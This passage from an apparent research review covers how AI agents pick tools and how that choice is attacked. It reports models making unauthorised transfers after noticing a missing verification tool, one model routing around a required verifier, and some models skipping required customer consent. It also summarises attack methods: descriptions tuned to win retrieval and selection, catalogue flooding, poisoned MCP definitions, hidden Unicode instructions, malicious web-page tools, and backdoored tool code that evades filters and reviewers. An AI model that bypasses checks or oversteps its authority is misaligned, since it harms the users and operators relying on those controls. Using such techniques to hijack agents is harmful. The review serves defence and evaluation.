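No study appears to have tested what an agent does when it doesn't know that a check exists. Such an agent has even less reason to stop than one that knows, and Liu and colleagues found that some models went ahead even when they knew. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing and then made unauthorised transfers of $500 in the simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 used another tool to get around a required verifier.

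### What developers can do about it

One remedy is a relevance threshold like LiteLLM's, which lets the search return nothing when no tool matches well enough. This should remove unrelated tools, and it makes clear to the model that no suitable tool was returned. The AgentAbstain results suggest that current models often respond well when a tool is obviously missing.

But the most dangerous substitutes are usually close matches, so a similarity threshold may not remove them. If send_message were missing from the index in the invented example of telling Maria about a meeting, both calendar tools would still pass LiteLLM's default threshold of 0.3, because their similarity was about 0.8. A threshold of 0.85 would remove them, but it would also reject correct tools with less well-worded descriptions. An empty result can also mislead the model into concluding that no such tool exists. It would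 be more accurate to report that nothing matched this query and suggest trying other words.

Always loading the checking tools would address the payment case more directly, because the model would see verify_bank_details whether or not it searched for it. Some products already allow this for frequently used tools. The approach is practical for a few general checks, but a company with dozens of approval rules would soon fill the context again. The model also has to use the tool and act on the result. In the AgentAbstain scenarios where the problem emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after the model had read the warning in a tool's output.

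Enforcing the check outside the model is more dependable. The payment service can refuse any transfer to a new account that lacks a verification record, whatever the search returned or the model decided. If the refusal names the missing check, the agent learns of the omission and can search for verify_bank_details. However, someone has to write the rule in advance. A rule about payments is easy to state, but few companies would think to forbid an agent from deleting an event and creating a new one.

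Zhao and colleagues tested a simple form of outside enforcement on six models. When a model called a missing tool or made up an argument value, software withdrew the call and inserted a fixed refusal. Across the tests with missing tools or missing details, this raised the pass rate in 11 of 12 comparisons and lowered it in none. When the software instead withdrew the call and asked the model to try again, models refused explicitly more often, but the pass rate fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. These were diagnostic tests, and the first method used the benchmark's record of the turn on which the model should hold back. A live system would not have that record, although it could easily check whether a called tool is on the model's current list.

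Asking the user to confirm irreversible calls suits the calendar case better, because nobody has to anticipate the workaround in a fixed rule. However, relying on the model to ask is risky. Zhao and colleagues examined a simulated airline help desk whose written policy requires the customer's consent before every change to the database. GPT-5.4 obtained consent for all 43 of its changes, though it was also the judge. Qwen3-14B obtained consent for 28.8% of its 66 changes. The benchmark's score doesn't depend on consent, so a model can pass without obtaining it.

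If the software asks instead, the question will at least appear every time. "Allow delete_event?" gives the user little information, while "This will delete the meeting and its guest list, because I found no tool for editing it" gives them a reason to refuse. People may approve frequent requests without reading them, so it makes sense to limit requests to calls that are hard to reverse. A user who has never heard of update_event still can't tell the agent to look for it, but they can change the meeting time themselves.

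## Tool descriptions written to win retrieval and selection

The retrieval misses described so far were accidental, but someone can also deliberately make an agent pick the wrong tool. Each tool's developer writes its description. A search ranks tools by how well their descriptions fit the request, regardless of what the tools do, and the model then chooses a tool based on the same text.

After choosing a tool, the agent usually just runs it. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) points out that agents do little to check why they selected a skill, so a harmful one can feed false output into their later reasoning. Rival developers can also lose calls and, where they charge by use, income. Document search has the same weakness. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, review attacks in which someone plants documents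 in a collection so that a language model will retrieve them and give a wrong answer.

### Honest optimisation, exaggeration and attack

Suppose the developer of send_message adds "Use this to tell someone that plans have changed" to its description. The sentence is true, and it helps the search match the request about Maria's meeting. This is honest optimisation, much like the sample requests that ScaleMCP and Toollery add to their indexes. Claiming without evidence that send_message is the most reliable messaging tool available is exaggeration, although the tool still sends the message. In a selection attack, the developer writes the name or description so that agents choose the tool over honest equivalents, regardless of merit. In the worst case, the tool delivers Maria's message and also sends a copy to a stranger.

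*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, puts keyword stuffing, unsupported claims about speed or security, and text tuned to the search's embeddings into a single category, and assumes that the promoted tool is malicious. The same techniques would also work for an ordinary company that wanted more customers. A reader often can't tell from the description whether it promotes a malicious tool or an ordinary one, because that depends on whether the claims are true and what the tool does when an agent calls it.

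A sharp rise in a tool's use is poor evidence of an attack, because honest improvements to its description can have the same effect. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found that when functionally equivalent servers competed, one whose descriptions met the study's quality standards was selected 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. Many servers could make such improvements. Of the 10,831 MCP servers the study examined, 73% had repeated tool names, 3,449 gave wrong meanings for parameters, and 3,093 didn't describe what their tools return.

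Unsupported claims can also work. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with suitably edited descriptions more than ten times as often as tools with the original ones. *MPMA* (2025) compares blunt self-praise with a subtler advertising style. In its example of the subtler style, the model's stated reason for choosing the tool is that it is reliable and precise, but the only evidence for this is the tool's description.

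### Reaching the list and winning the choice

An attacker's tool has to get through both steps, so its overall chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(the search returns the tool) × P(the model picks it, once the search has returned it)

If the search returns the attacker's tool for 60% of requests and the model then picks it in 83% of those cases, the attack succeeds about half the time (0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5), so anyone who read only the 83% figure would overestimate the danger.

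The second probability depends on the other tools on the list. A tool that usually beats one rival may do worse against nine, so multiplying figures from different experiments can give a misleading result. The formula also assumes that the tool is already in the catalogue. Many experiments start from a list that includes the attacker's tool, so they measure only the second probability.

### ToolHijacker: an attack on both steps

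ToolHijacker, an attack that Shi, Yuan and colleagues introduced in April 2025, uses a tool description written to win both retrieval and selection. The attacker can publish a tool and knows what kind of task to capture, such as questions about the weather. The attacker can't see the catalogue, the search model, the language model or the number of results the search returns, and can't send test requests, so they prepare the description on a stand-in system. One part of the description is intended to make the search return the tool, and another is intended to make the language model select it.

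The main tests used two catalogues, one with 199 tools from the MetaTool benchmark and the other with 9,650 from ToolBench. Each catalogue had seven tasks with 100 differently worded requests per task, and the search returned five tools for each request. GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool for 96.43% of the MetaTool requests and 85.14% of the ToolBench requests. This attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves their aim, ranged from 70% to 100% across eight models, both catalogues and two versions of the attack.

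On MetaTool, the search returned the attacker's tool every time, so the 96.43% is the rate at which the model chose it. On ToolBench, the search returned it for 95.14% of requests, which means GPT-4o picked it about 89% of the times it was on the list.

On one MetaTool task, Shi and colleagues also tested each part of the description separately:

| Description | Search returned the tool | GPT-4o picked the tool (share of all requests) |
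|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% |
| Selection part only | 65% | 63% |

Matching the requests well was not enough to get the tool chosen, presumably because the legitimate tools matched them too. But when the tool reached the list, the selection part of its description almost always got it chosen.

The attack worked about equally well against four search models on that task, and it still succeeded for 89% of requests when the search returned only one tool. All four were embedding models, so the figures may not carry over to Anthropic's built-in search, Codex and Hermes, which match words. Word matching may still offer little protection, because a description that resembles many requests will usually share words with those requests.

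Shi and colleagues then tried two defences that train a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. The attack succeeded for 93% to nearly 100% of requests with StruQ, and for 87% to 97% with SecAlign. They attribute this to the attack's tool descriptions, which stay on the subject of the task and contain no jarring commands. A model also can't ignore tool descriptions altogether, because it needs them to choose a tool.

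Detecting the malicious descriptions worked little better. One method, known-answer detection, gives a model a simple instruction followed by the suspect text and checks whether the model still carries out the instruction. It caught none of the malicious descriptions. Another method looks for short stretches of text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. On MetaTool, it missed six of the seven descriptions (85.71%) from the more fluent version of the attack, which had only one malicious description per task. On ToolBench, it missed all seven and wrongly flagged about 3% of the legitimate descriptions, or nearly 290 tools.

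### Attacks on the search alone

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested retrieval and selection in separate experiments. For retrieval, they added about 20 tokens to the files of 100 skills from ClawHub, a public registry for the OpenClaw agent, to raise each skill's rank for a broad query such as "email". With an OpenAI embedding model, 80% of the altered skills reached the top ten. But they ranked each skill against the top 20 in its category, and the altered skills came from that same top 20, so about half would have reached the top ten anyway. The stronger result is that 56% reached the top three, compared with about 15% expected by chance.

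These results required an attacker who could see the search's scores. When Saha, Faghih and Feizi tuned the text using only the scores of a different embedding model, about 50% of the skills reached the top ten and 14% to 18% reached the top three, roughly what chance would give. With full access to the other model's internals, 60% to 62% reached the top ten. ToolHijacker worked much better against a search model it had not been tuned on, perhaps because it controlled all of a short description, whereas the tokens added to a skill made up only about 1% of its file.

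Download counts partly protected established skills. In a ranking modelled on ClawHub's, which rewards popularity, altered skills with an average number of downloads still beat the originals 74% of the time. Altered skills with no downloads beat newly published ones 94% of the time at launch, but only 40% an hour later, when the competing skills had presumably gained some downloads.

*ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes many tools at once to fill every place in the search results. If this works, the model can only pick one of the attacker's tools or decline to use any. On ToolBench, the attack reached a success rate of up to 95% with added tools amounting to 1% of the catalogue. Defences that examine the search results can remove the attacker's tools, but they can't restore a legitimate tool that the search didn't return. If the attacker targeted searches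 for payment checks, for example, an agent might never find verify_bank_details.

This attack needs a registry that accepts up to hundreds of tools from one source, and Jawad and Brunel exclude vetted company catalogues from their claims. The attacker doesn't need to see the search or the legitimate tools, but does need a set of requests like those users will make.

### ToolTweak: five equivalent tools

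In *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a legitimate provider that wants its tool called more often than its competitors' tools. The provider can see the whole catalogue, a sample of users' requests and statistics on how often agents choose each tool. It uses this information to revise its tool's name and description, much as a company might test different versions of an advertisement.

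In each of ten tasks, such as forecasting the weather or checking an email address, the model saw the same five equivalent tools, so an equal share of selections would be 20% each. The test had no retrieval step and therefore measures only the probability of selection. With DeepSeek's chat model, altering a tool raised its average share from 20.2% to 81.6%. With the other five models, the average share of an altered tool ranged from 34.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.6% for gpt-oss-20b. These figures use the best version found for each tool, so they slightly overstate the attack's effectiveness. When the provider couldn't see requests or competing tools, the share still reached about 60%, compared with about 80% with full information.

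Sneh and colleagues also tested a much cruder method, a simplified version of the edits by Faghih and colleagues, which added the same passage of unsupported praise to each description. Its average share across the six models was 65%, compared with 56% for ToolTweak, and it beat ToolTweak on every model except DeepSeek.

ToolTweak lost less than fixed praise did when a model rewrote all the descriptions in neutral language before anyone made a request. The share won by fixed praise fell from 65% to 27%, close to an equal share, while ToolTweak's fell from 56% to 39%. ToolTweak's share recovered to 49% when the provider tuned its text against the rewriting. One likely reason ToolTweak lost less is that it changes both names and descriptions, while the defence rewrote only the descriptions. A catalogue using this defence might do better if it also assigned neutral names.

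### Tool spoofing: descriptions that pass as honest

In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (October 2026), Dai, Sun and Tao aimed to write tool descriptions that people and scanners could not tell from honest ones. The attacker copies an existing tool's purpose but can't see the target agent, its users' requests or its other tools. As in ToolHijacker, the attacker prepares the description using a stand-in model.

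The main tests do not include retrieval. The model is given a fixed set of 10 or 20 tools that contains the honest tool, the attacker's imitation and other tools that mostly do unrelated things. The attack's average success rate is 83.23%, which seems to be the mean of six tests on Llama 3.3 70B, the stand-in model. On four other models, the attack averaged 81.91%, with a high of 92.13% on GPT-5. These are all values for the second probability. Nobody has measured how often a search would return the imitation, so the 60% in the earlier calculation is still invented. An imitation worded like the original would probably appear in many of the same searches, but it would also be missed by searches that miss the original.

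Only two tools on the list suit the request, so a model with no preference between them would choose the imitation about half the time. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing how often such a model would choose the imitation in each study.

| Test | What the attacker's tool had to do | Result | With no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o on MetaTool | Reach a list of five and win the choice | 96.43% | About 20% |
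| Sneh and colleagues, DeepSeek | Beat four equivalent tools | 81.6% | 20% |
| Saha, Faghih and Feizi, four models | Beat the original skill in a paired choice | 77.6% | 50% |
| Dai and colleagues, GPT-5 | Beat one equivalent tool among ten tools | 92.13% | About 50% |
| Dai and colleagues, three honest equivalents | Beat three equivalent tools | 75.88% | 25% |

The last row is better evidence for the attack than the headline average. With three honest alternatives available, the imitation was chosen three times as often as it would have been if selections were split equally. By contrast, the advertising-style descriptions from *MPMA* averaged only 39% on the four other models in Dai and colleagues' tests, which is less than half, so the style gave the tool no visible advantage there.

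### Older models, small lists and attackers' own tests

Most of the target models are now old. ToolHijacker's targets included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ToolTweak's included Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Dai and colleagues tested one model released in 2026, Qwen3.8-27B, which chose the imitation 75.18% of the time on both of their single-tool benchmarks. That was the lowest rate among the four models they tested on one benchmark and the second lowest on the other. But GPT-5, which is newer than most of the targets, was the most easily misled on both. The results therefore don't suggest that newer models resist these attacks better.

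The tool lists are also short. When Dai and colleagues increased the number of tools from 10 to 20, the attack success rate on their own benchmark fell from 88.65% to 80.14% with Llama 3.3 70B. Part of that drop may come from the model's difficulty with longer lists, since its accuracy without an attack also fell, from 81.7% to 76.2%.

Attacks tend to score highest in their inventors' own tests. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (2025) reports success rates of 81% to 95% across ten scenarios and four agents, without injected instructions. The same attack reached 52% to 73% in Dai and colleagues' single-tool tests on Llama 3.3 70B. In the same tests, ToolHijacker averaged 68% on the four other models. The set-ups differ, and Dai and colleagues had a competing method to promote, so their lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate.

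It is also unclear how often real catalogues offer several interchangeable tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a census of 24,135 and found no near-duplicate descriptions by different authors. This is only weak evidence that tests with several equivalent tools are unrealistic, because two tools can do the same job under quite different descriptions, and a sample of 400 would contain only about three matching pairs even if every server in the census had exactly one twin. Companies also don't install tools at random, and the workplace assistant that Gillespie and Perry studied had several overlapping tools.

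These success rates mostly measure how often agents chose the attacker's tools, not whether those tools caused harm. Dai and colleagues built no malicious tools, and the tools in ToolFlood's tests did nothing when an agent called them. Dai and colleagues published a harmless version of their server on an MCP platform and report 100% success in a simulation with the coding agent Cline, but they don't say how many requests they tried.

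### Preferences with no attacker present

Models can favour one of two equivalent tools even when nobody has tried to influence them. In early trials, Sneh and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 strongly preferred whichever tool came first, so they shuffled the order in their main tests. They also gave models two identical tools whose names differed only in a final "1" or "2", and the models chose them at drastically different rates. Sneh and colleagues suspect that the numbers look like a ranking.

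If agents prefer tools listed early, the two probabilities in the formula would be linked, because the tool that ranks highest in the search also appears first in the list. ToolHijacker's results may show this effect. One version of the attack succeeded 95% of the time with OpenAI's embedding model and 100% with the other three, although all four always returned the attacker's tool. Shi and colleagues say that OpenAI's model ranked it lower. Shuffling the results before the agent reads them would remove any advantage of position, but it would also discard useful information about relevance.

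These preferences can change without notice. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of bias between equivalent tools, found unusually large variation in DeepSeek's choices for some groups of tools. The provider had silently updated the model before one of the later runs. A developer whose tool suddenly loses half its calls might suspect a competitor's new description when the cause is a model update.

Some preferences also affect safety directly. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* counts over-privileged tool selection, described earlier, as one of these biases. An attacker could exploit it by offering a tool with broad access, although the study did not test this.

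### Why filters miss natural-sounding descriptions

Dai and colleagues ran their descriptions through five detectors. Three combine keyword rules with other checks, and two ask a language model for a verdict. The highest detection rate was 4.25% on the benchmark they built from real MCP tools and 6.36% on MetaTool. These rates are consistent with two and three detections, respectively, out of 47 descriptions per benchmark.

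The same detectors did much better against blunter attacks. All three keyword-based detectors caught every description with a conspicuous tag marking it as important. They missed most ToolHijacker descriptions, but one of the language-model detectors caught 85.3% of them on the first benchmark and 78.7% on MetaTool. This contradicts Shi and colleagues' claim that ToolHijacker's text contains no obvious instructions, at least for the versions Dai and colleagues generated. The example Dai and colleagues print includes a direct command to the model.

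Filters of this kind look for text that doesn't belong in a tool description, such as commands, suspicious tags or garbled phrases. A spoofed description contains none of these, just an explanation of what the tool does and some mild praise, as many honest descriptions do. The tool is dangerous because of its code or because a claim about its quality is false, and neither problem is visible in the text.

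Making a filter stricter doesn't solve this. Dai and colleagues also tried PromptLocate, a detector for injected instructions, and it flagged every honest description as malicious. Tool descriptions routinely tell a model what to do and when, so they resemble the instructions that such detectors look for. Sneh and colleagues found that ToolTweak's descriptions had lower perplexity on average than the originals, so a perplexity filter set to catch them would also have penalised honest text that was similarly predictable.

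Length is a somewhat better clue, since ToolTweak's descriptions were usually much longer than the originals. Length and perplexity together separated most of ToolTweak's descriptions from the originals, though Sneh and colleagues didn't build a detector from this. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) reports that limiting description length cut the success rate of an earlier, command-heavy attack from 81.2% to 31%. Filters already caught that attack with 73.18% accuracy on average. But ToolHijacker's descriptions were no longer than typical honest ones, so a length limit would not have stopped them.

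Human reviewers seem to face the same difficulty. Dai and colleagues recruited 20 people online and asked them to rank sets of six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). Honest descriptions had an average rank of 4.03, spoofed ones 4.00 and ToolHijacker's 2.68. A study this small could easily miss a modest difference between honest and spoofed descriptions. Each set also included two blatant attacks, which probably made the subtler ones look innocent by comparison. Cline shows users a tool's description before each call, which should help them notice a blatant command but not a plausible imitation.

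Checking tool descriptions for imitation might work better than checking them for commands. Dai and colleagues' method starts from the honest tool's description, so the resulting description may stay similar enough for software to flag it as a near-copy by a different author. Judging by Afsar's sample, this rule would rarely flag honest tools, although false alarms would be more common across a whole registry. The rule would not catch a malicious tool with an original description.

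*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) tested how well models choose tools when other publishers keep adding distracting ones. It used four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and only added tools that a real publisher could deploy. For each of five kinds of distraction, the upper statistical bound on how often the models chose correctly was below the lower bound without distraction. None of the mitigations it tried closed the gap.

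Removing the bias completely would still leave a security problem. If five tools have equally good descriptions and one of them steals data, an unbiased agent will call that one for a fifth of its requests. Neutral wording can remove a malicious tool's advantage over other tools, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

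## Who can add or change a tool in the catalogue

A selection attack only works if the attacker's tool is in the catalogue. Someone has to publish the tool, and a user or administrator usually has to connect the server that offers it. A harmless tool can also become harmful if its developer changes it or someone else takes control of its server.

### From publication to search results

Suppose a developer creates an MCP server with a tool called send_message. The developer writes both the tool's code and its definition, and nobody else has to check that they match. If the server runs on the developer's own computers, users can't inspect the code.

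The developer then lists the server in a public or company registry. Each registry sets its own checks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *MCP-ITP* that MCP has no common security review for tools on public marketplaces. MCP also doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically. According to *MCP-38*, trust rests only on the server's web address or, for a program on the user's computer, its file path.

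Next, a user connects the server. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the application shows the tools' names and sometimes their descriptions, and the user approves the server once. In a company such as PayPal, an administrator approves it instead. After that, nobody has to read the definitions again.

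The server can return a different tool definition the next time the application asks for its tools. MCP has a notification for such changes, but Rashidi points out that it only signals that the old list is out of date. The application doesn't have to ask the user for approval again. An index that updates automatically will also pick up the new text.

When a user later asks the agent to tell Maria about a meeting, the search compares that request with whatever text is in the index. It doesn't check who published send_message, whether anyone approved the current wording or what the code does.

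### Four problems and when they cause harm

| Problem | What is wrong | When it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | The definition contains instructions to the model | Once the model has read the definition, even if the agent never calls the tool |
| Look-alike name | A tool or server has the same name as a trusted one, or a very similar name | When the agent calls the tool |
| Definition changed after approval | The server replaces the text that someone approved | On reading, if the new text contains instructions, and otherwise on a call |
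| Harmful code behind an honest description | The code does something that the description doesn't mention | When the code runs, which normally takes a call |

A poisoned definition works by getting the model to call another tool, often a legitimate one with more access, because the definition can't send an email or open a file by itself. For example, the definition of a text-formatting tool might contain an instruction about where to send messages. The agent could then use send_message to send a user's message to a stranger without calling the formatting tool. The log would show only a call to a trusted tool. Blocking the formatting tool from running wouldn't prevent this, but checking the recipient could.

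An MCP server on the user's computer is a program that starts when the application connects to it, so harmful code in it could run before the agent calls any of its tools.

### How often models follow poisoned definitions

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested tool poisoning on 45 real MCP servers with a total of 353 tools. In each test, they placed one poisoned tool in the prompt alongside one server's legitimate tools, then gave the model an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted, such as reading a private security key. The abstract gives 1,348 test cases, but the paper's breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

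The test covered 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The attack success rate averaged 36.5% across these 20 set-ups, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explicitly refused more often than any other model, but in less than 3% of cases. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show how current ones would do.

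The most successful attacks changed a detail in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and worked 46.7% of the time. Attacks meant to make the model call a different tool worked 36.7% of the time when the user had asked for the poisoned tool's apparent function, and 26.7% when the tool was disguised as a background process. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed detail is harder for a model to detect because the call still fits the request.

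They also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence on reasoning supports this. Attacks on the four Qwen3 models succeeded about 15% of the time on average without reasoning and 45% with it. The evidence on size is weaker. With reasoning on, the attack success rate was 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion.

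An older benchmark hid malicious instructions in the results of tool calls. The same instructions almost never worked when placed in tool definitions, succeeding in at most 0.1% of cases with Qwen3-8b. Testing a model on instructions hidden in one of these places is therefore a poor way to predict how it will handle them in the other.

The MCP-ITP study, from January 2026, automated the search for effective wording for a poisoned tool's definition. Its attacker can see an honest server's tools but not the users' requests or the inner workings of the agent's model. The attacker tries to make the agent call a powerful honest tool instead of the one the user needs, while the poisoned tool itself stays unused. One language model repeatedly rewrites the definition, and two others judge whether it works and whether it looks malicious.

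This attack succeeded in between 7.4% and 84.2% of 548 cases from MCPTox, depending on the model. The average over the 12 set-ups was about 53%, compared with 37% for the handwritten definitions. Li and colleagues used models from the same period as MCPTox, so the higher average is evidence of better attacks rather than weaker models, although they ran each set-up only once.

### Tools that a web page adds or replaces

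WebMCP, a newer protocol, lets a website offer tools directly to an agent that visits it. These tools don't go through a registry, and the user doesn't install them. Many pages run scripts from other companies, such as advertisers, and one of those scripts could add a tool or replace a legitimate one.

In June 2026, Lee, Chang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, 2026). The agents had four tasks, including paying for an online order and updating a graphics driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data reached the attacker.

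An attacker can go further than a look-alike name and replace a legitimate tool with a malicious one of the same name. This succeeded in 94% of runs when the script removed the legitimate tool and took over its name, and in 100% when the malicious tool had the name first. A model that sees only one tool called checkout has nothing to compare it with. Agents completed the user's task in only 17% to 18% of runs under these attacks. Lee and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to how they designed their malicious tools, and expect that a real attacker could return convincing results.

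Adding a tool with a misleading description succeeded less often, in 36% to 61% of runs, but it was harder to notice because agents still completed 81% to 85% of the tasks. The models also differed more. With one type of description, Claude Opus 4.6 never called the malicious tool in 40 runs, while the attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 72% of runs.

Newer models didn't resist replacement much better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which failed every time. One kind of misleading description succeeded 74% of the time on average with the older models and 59% with the newer ones. The rate fell from 75% to 38% for Claude but rose from 72% to 78% for OpenAI's models.

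Tool authors can also label a tool as read-only. In one test, adding this label to a malicious tool led agents to call it in 87% of runs, but the figure was only 6% in a different test with the label. The tools' names and wording probably explain part of this gap. The label is only the author's claim, so an agent that treats it as a safety check can be misled.

The tests used a software substitute for the browser feature, not Chrome's own version. Results in an actual browser could be different.

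### When a search returns a poisoned definition

In MCPTox, the model has the poisoned definition from the start, so the definition can affect any request. With deferred loading, the definition enters the context during the session and only if a search returns it, so an agent that never searches for anything similar won't read it. As with a selection attack, the chance of success is the product of two probabilities. The first is still the chance that a search returns the tool, but the second is now the chance that the model follows the instructions once it has read them.

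If the search returned a poisoned definition for 20% of the requests the attacker targets, and the model followed it 36.5% of the time, the attack would succeed for about 7% of those requests. The 20% is hypothetical, and an attacker can raise it by wording the definition so that the search returns it more often, as in ToolHijacker.

The attacker also doesn't have to get the tool selected. A description that the search returns but the model rarely selects, like the retrieval-only version of ToolHijacker's description, fails as a selection attack but could be enough for tool poisoning, because a model given five tools reads all five definitions before it picks one.

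With deferred loading, the model may also read the poisoned definition after it has opened private files or customer records. No study seems to have measured whether this timing makes an attack more or less likely to succeed, and the indirect evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that instructions near the end of the context have more influence, and Anthropic's search adds definitions after the existing text. But in the WebMCP tests, one kind of misleading description worked in 82% of runs when it appeared before any sensitive information, 62% when it appeared afterwards and 28% when it appeared just before the final step.

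Some text from tool developers, such as the tool names and server instructions in Claude Code, is visible to the model before any search. An attacker who controls any of this text can reach the model even if the search returns nothing.

### Harmful code behind an honest description

A tool can have a truthful-looking definition and still do damage. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, February 2026) studied this by having language models write tools with 13 harmful behaviours, including stealing files, deleting records, misusing passwords and slowing the agent down. Models with their usual safety training also produced such tools, and the commercial ones did so for an average of one to three cents per tool.

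Researchers inserted harmful code into 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces. In a sample of 130, every tool still did its advertised job and also carried out the harmful action. Neither the user nor the model would have any obvious reason to suspect such a tool. It runs with the agent's access to the computer, so a currency converter could read saved passwords even though its definition mentions only exchange rates.

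The harmful code in this study ran only when an agent called the tool. Deferred loading therefore gives some protection, because the agent has to find the tool before it can call it. However, the search can't distinguish the altered tool from the original, because their definitions are the same.

### What is known about real registries

In 2026 the security company OX Security published a count of 15,465 MCP servers in three registries: the official one, GitHub's and the marketplace for the coding agent Cline. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the servers used 5,095 hostnames, the internet names that lead to the computers running them. More than 100 of the hostnames (over 2%) no longer led to any computer, and some were for sale.

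Anyone who bought one of those names could run a different server at an address the registry still listed. Users and applications that trusted the address would have no warning. We can't treat the 2% as a share of servers, because one hostname can serve many of them. OX sells security products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such risks, but other researchers could check whether a hostname still resolves.

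There is less evidence on how carefully registries screen new entries. OX Security lists "poisoned" MCP registries among its research findings. A news article, *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw that Anthropic calls a feature*, reports that OX submitted a harmless test entry to 11 registries and that nine accepted it without a security review. This second-hand account of a vendor's test is only a rough guide to registries' admission rules.

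*MCP-38* mentions community reports of poisoned descriptions in two other registries, Smithery and Glama. These reports suggest that tool poisoning has occurred outside laboratories, but they don't show how common it is.

mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026* describes the backdoor in the postmark-mcp package, from September 2025, as the first confirmed case of a malicious MCP package in real use. A backdoor is a harmful function hidden in software, so this case belongs with harmful code rather than tool poisoning. A brief description on a website about MCP is thin evidence for an incident, though, and doesn't establish how many people it affected.

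A flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects applications to MCP servers, is better documented. Rashidi confirmed its entry, CVE-2025-6514, in the US National Vulnerability Database. *MCP-38* explains that a malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on the user's computer during login setup, so the attack would need neither a poisoned definition nor a tool call. The database entry doesn't show that anyone exploited the flaw.

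Servers published in good faith can also have security flaws. In June 2025 another security company, Backslash Security, examined 7,000 MCP servers and found severe flaws in about 70. Someone who took over one of these servers might be able to change its tools without publishing anything new.

### What each defence can catch

| Defence | Tool poisoning | Look-alike name | Changed definition | Harmful code |
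|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before admission | If the reviewer can see and recognise the instruction | Often | No, because it happens later | Only if the reviewer can inspect the code |
| Verified publisher | No | Yes, if the user knows the real publisher | Only if someone else makes the change | No |
| Pinned definition | Only if the approved version was clean | No | Yes | No |
| Scanning | Some cases | Close copies | If it runs again after each change | Some kinds |

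A reviewer who reads a tool's definition before it enters the catalogue should notice a clear instruction to send emails to a stranger, if it is visible. Rashidi's July 2026 study shows how it could be hidden. Some valid characters are invisible in ordinary fonts, so an approval screen displays nothing where they occur, but the model still receives them. In Rashidi's example, a reviewer sees only "Formats code neatly", but the text sent to the model also contains a hidden instruction.

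Rashidi tested eight ways to place malicious text in tool definitions or results. In all eight, the text reached the point where an application would pass it to a model, and four got past a simple keyword filter. Only the method that used hidden characters got past both the filter and the simulated approval screen. The test shows that a person and a model can receive different text. It included no people or language models, so it does not show that a model would read the hidden text correctly or obey it.

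Hidden characters are fairly simple to counter. The application can show a visible mark for each one, or refuse definitions that contain them. A gateway could also remove them before indexing, as long as it sends the model the same cleaned text. These measures would not help against natural-sounding descriptions, which contain no hidden characters.

**Verified publishers.** If a registry confirms who runs each server, a stranger can't easily pose as a well-known company. The registry should tie identity to something harder to take over than a hostname, such as a cryptographic key, because a hostname can lapse and change owners. Verification can't show that a publisher is honest, and an attacker can still register under a new name and wait for users.

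Lee and colleagues tried a version of this for web pages. Their software recorded where each tool came from and rejected any later tool with the same name from a different source. They report that this cut the success rate of both replacement attacks to zero. But in one of those attacks the malicious tool registers first, so the rule as they describe it would keep the attacker's tool and reject the legitimate one. A reliable version would need a list, made in advance, of which source owns each name.

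Lee and colleagues also limited the information that tools from outside scripts could receive. Agents still called the malicious tools in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. This defence doesn't depend on the model detecting the deception. However, they simulated it in their own software and didn't test attacks designed to get around it.

Pinning a tool definition means storing a fingerprint of the approved text and asking for approval again if the text changes. ScaleMCP computes such fingerprints but uses them to update its index automatically. Rashidi found that MCP itself didn't force a new approval for any of the eight techniques, including one where the server changed a definition after the user had approved it.

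The index and the model both need to use the pinned version. If the index takes in a new description before anyone approves it, the unapproved text can influence the search. It would be safer to keep the old entry, or remove the tool from search, until someone approves the change. Developers often correct descriptions for good reasons, so approval requests could become frequent. Showing only the words that changed would make each request quicker to judge.

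Like ScaleMCP's fingerprints, a pinned definition doesn't detect changes to the tool's code. For software on the user's own computer, the application can also pin the version and check the files, but it has no comparable way to check the code on a remote server.

Scanning software can check far more tools than people can and repeat the check after every update, but its detection rate for poisoned definitions varies widely. One scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, using o1-mini, flagged 17.2% of the handwritten definitions but only 1.0% of those from MCP-ITP. A second method flagged 77.4% of the handwritten definitions and 31.4% of those from MCP-ITP. Li and colleagues found that scanners detected more when they used stronger models, so a scanner with a current model may do better than these rates.

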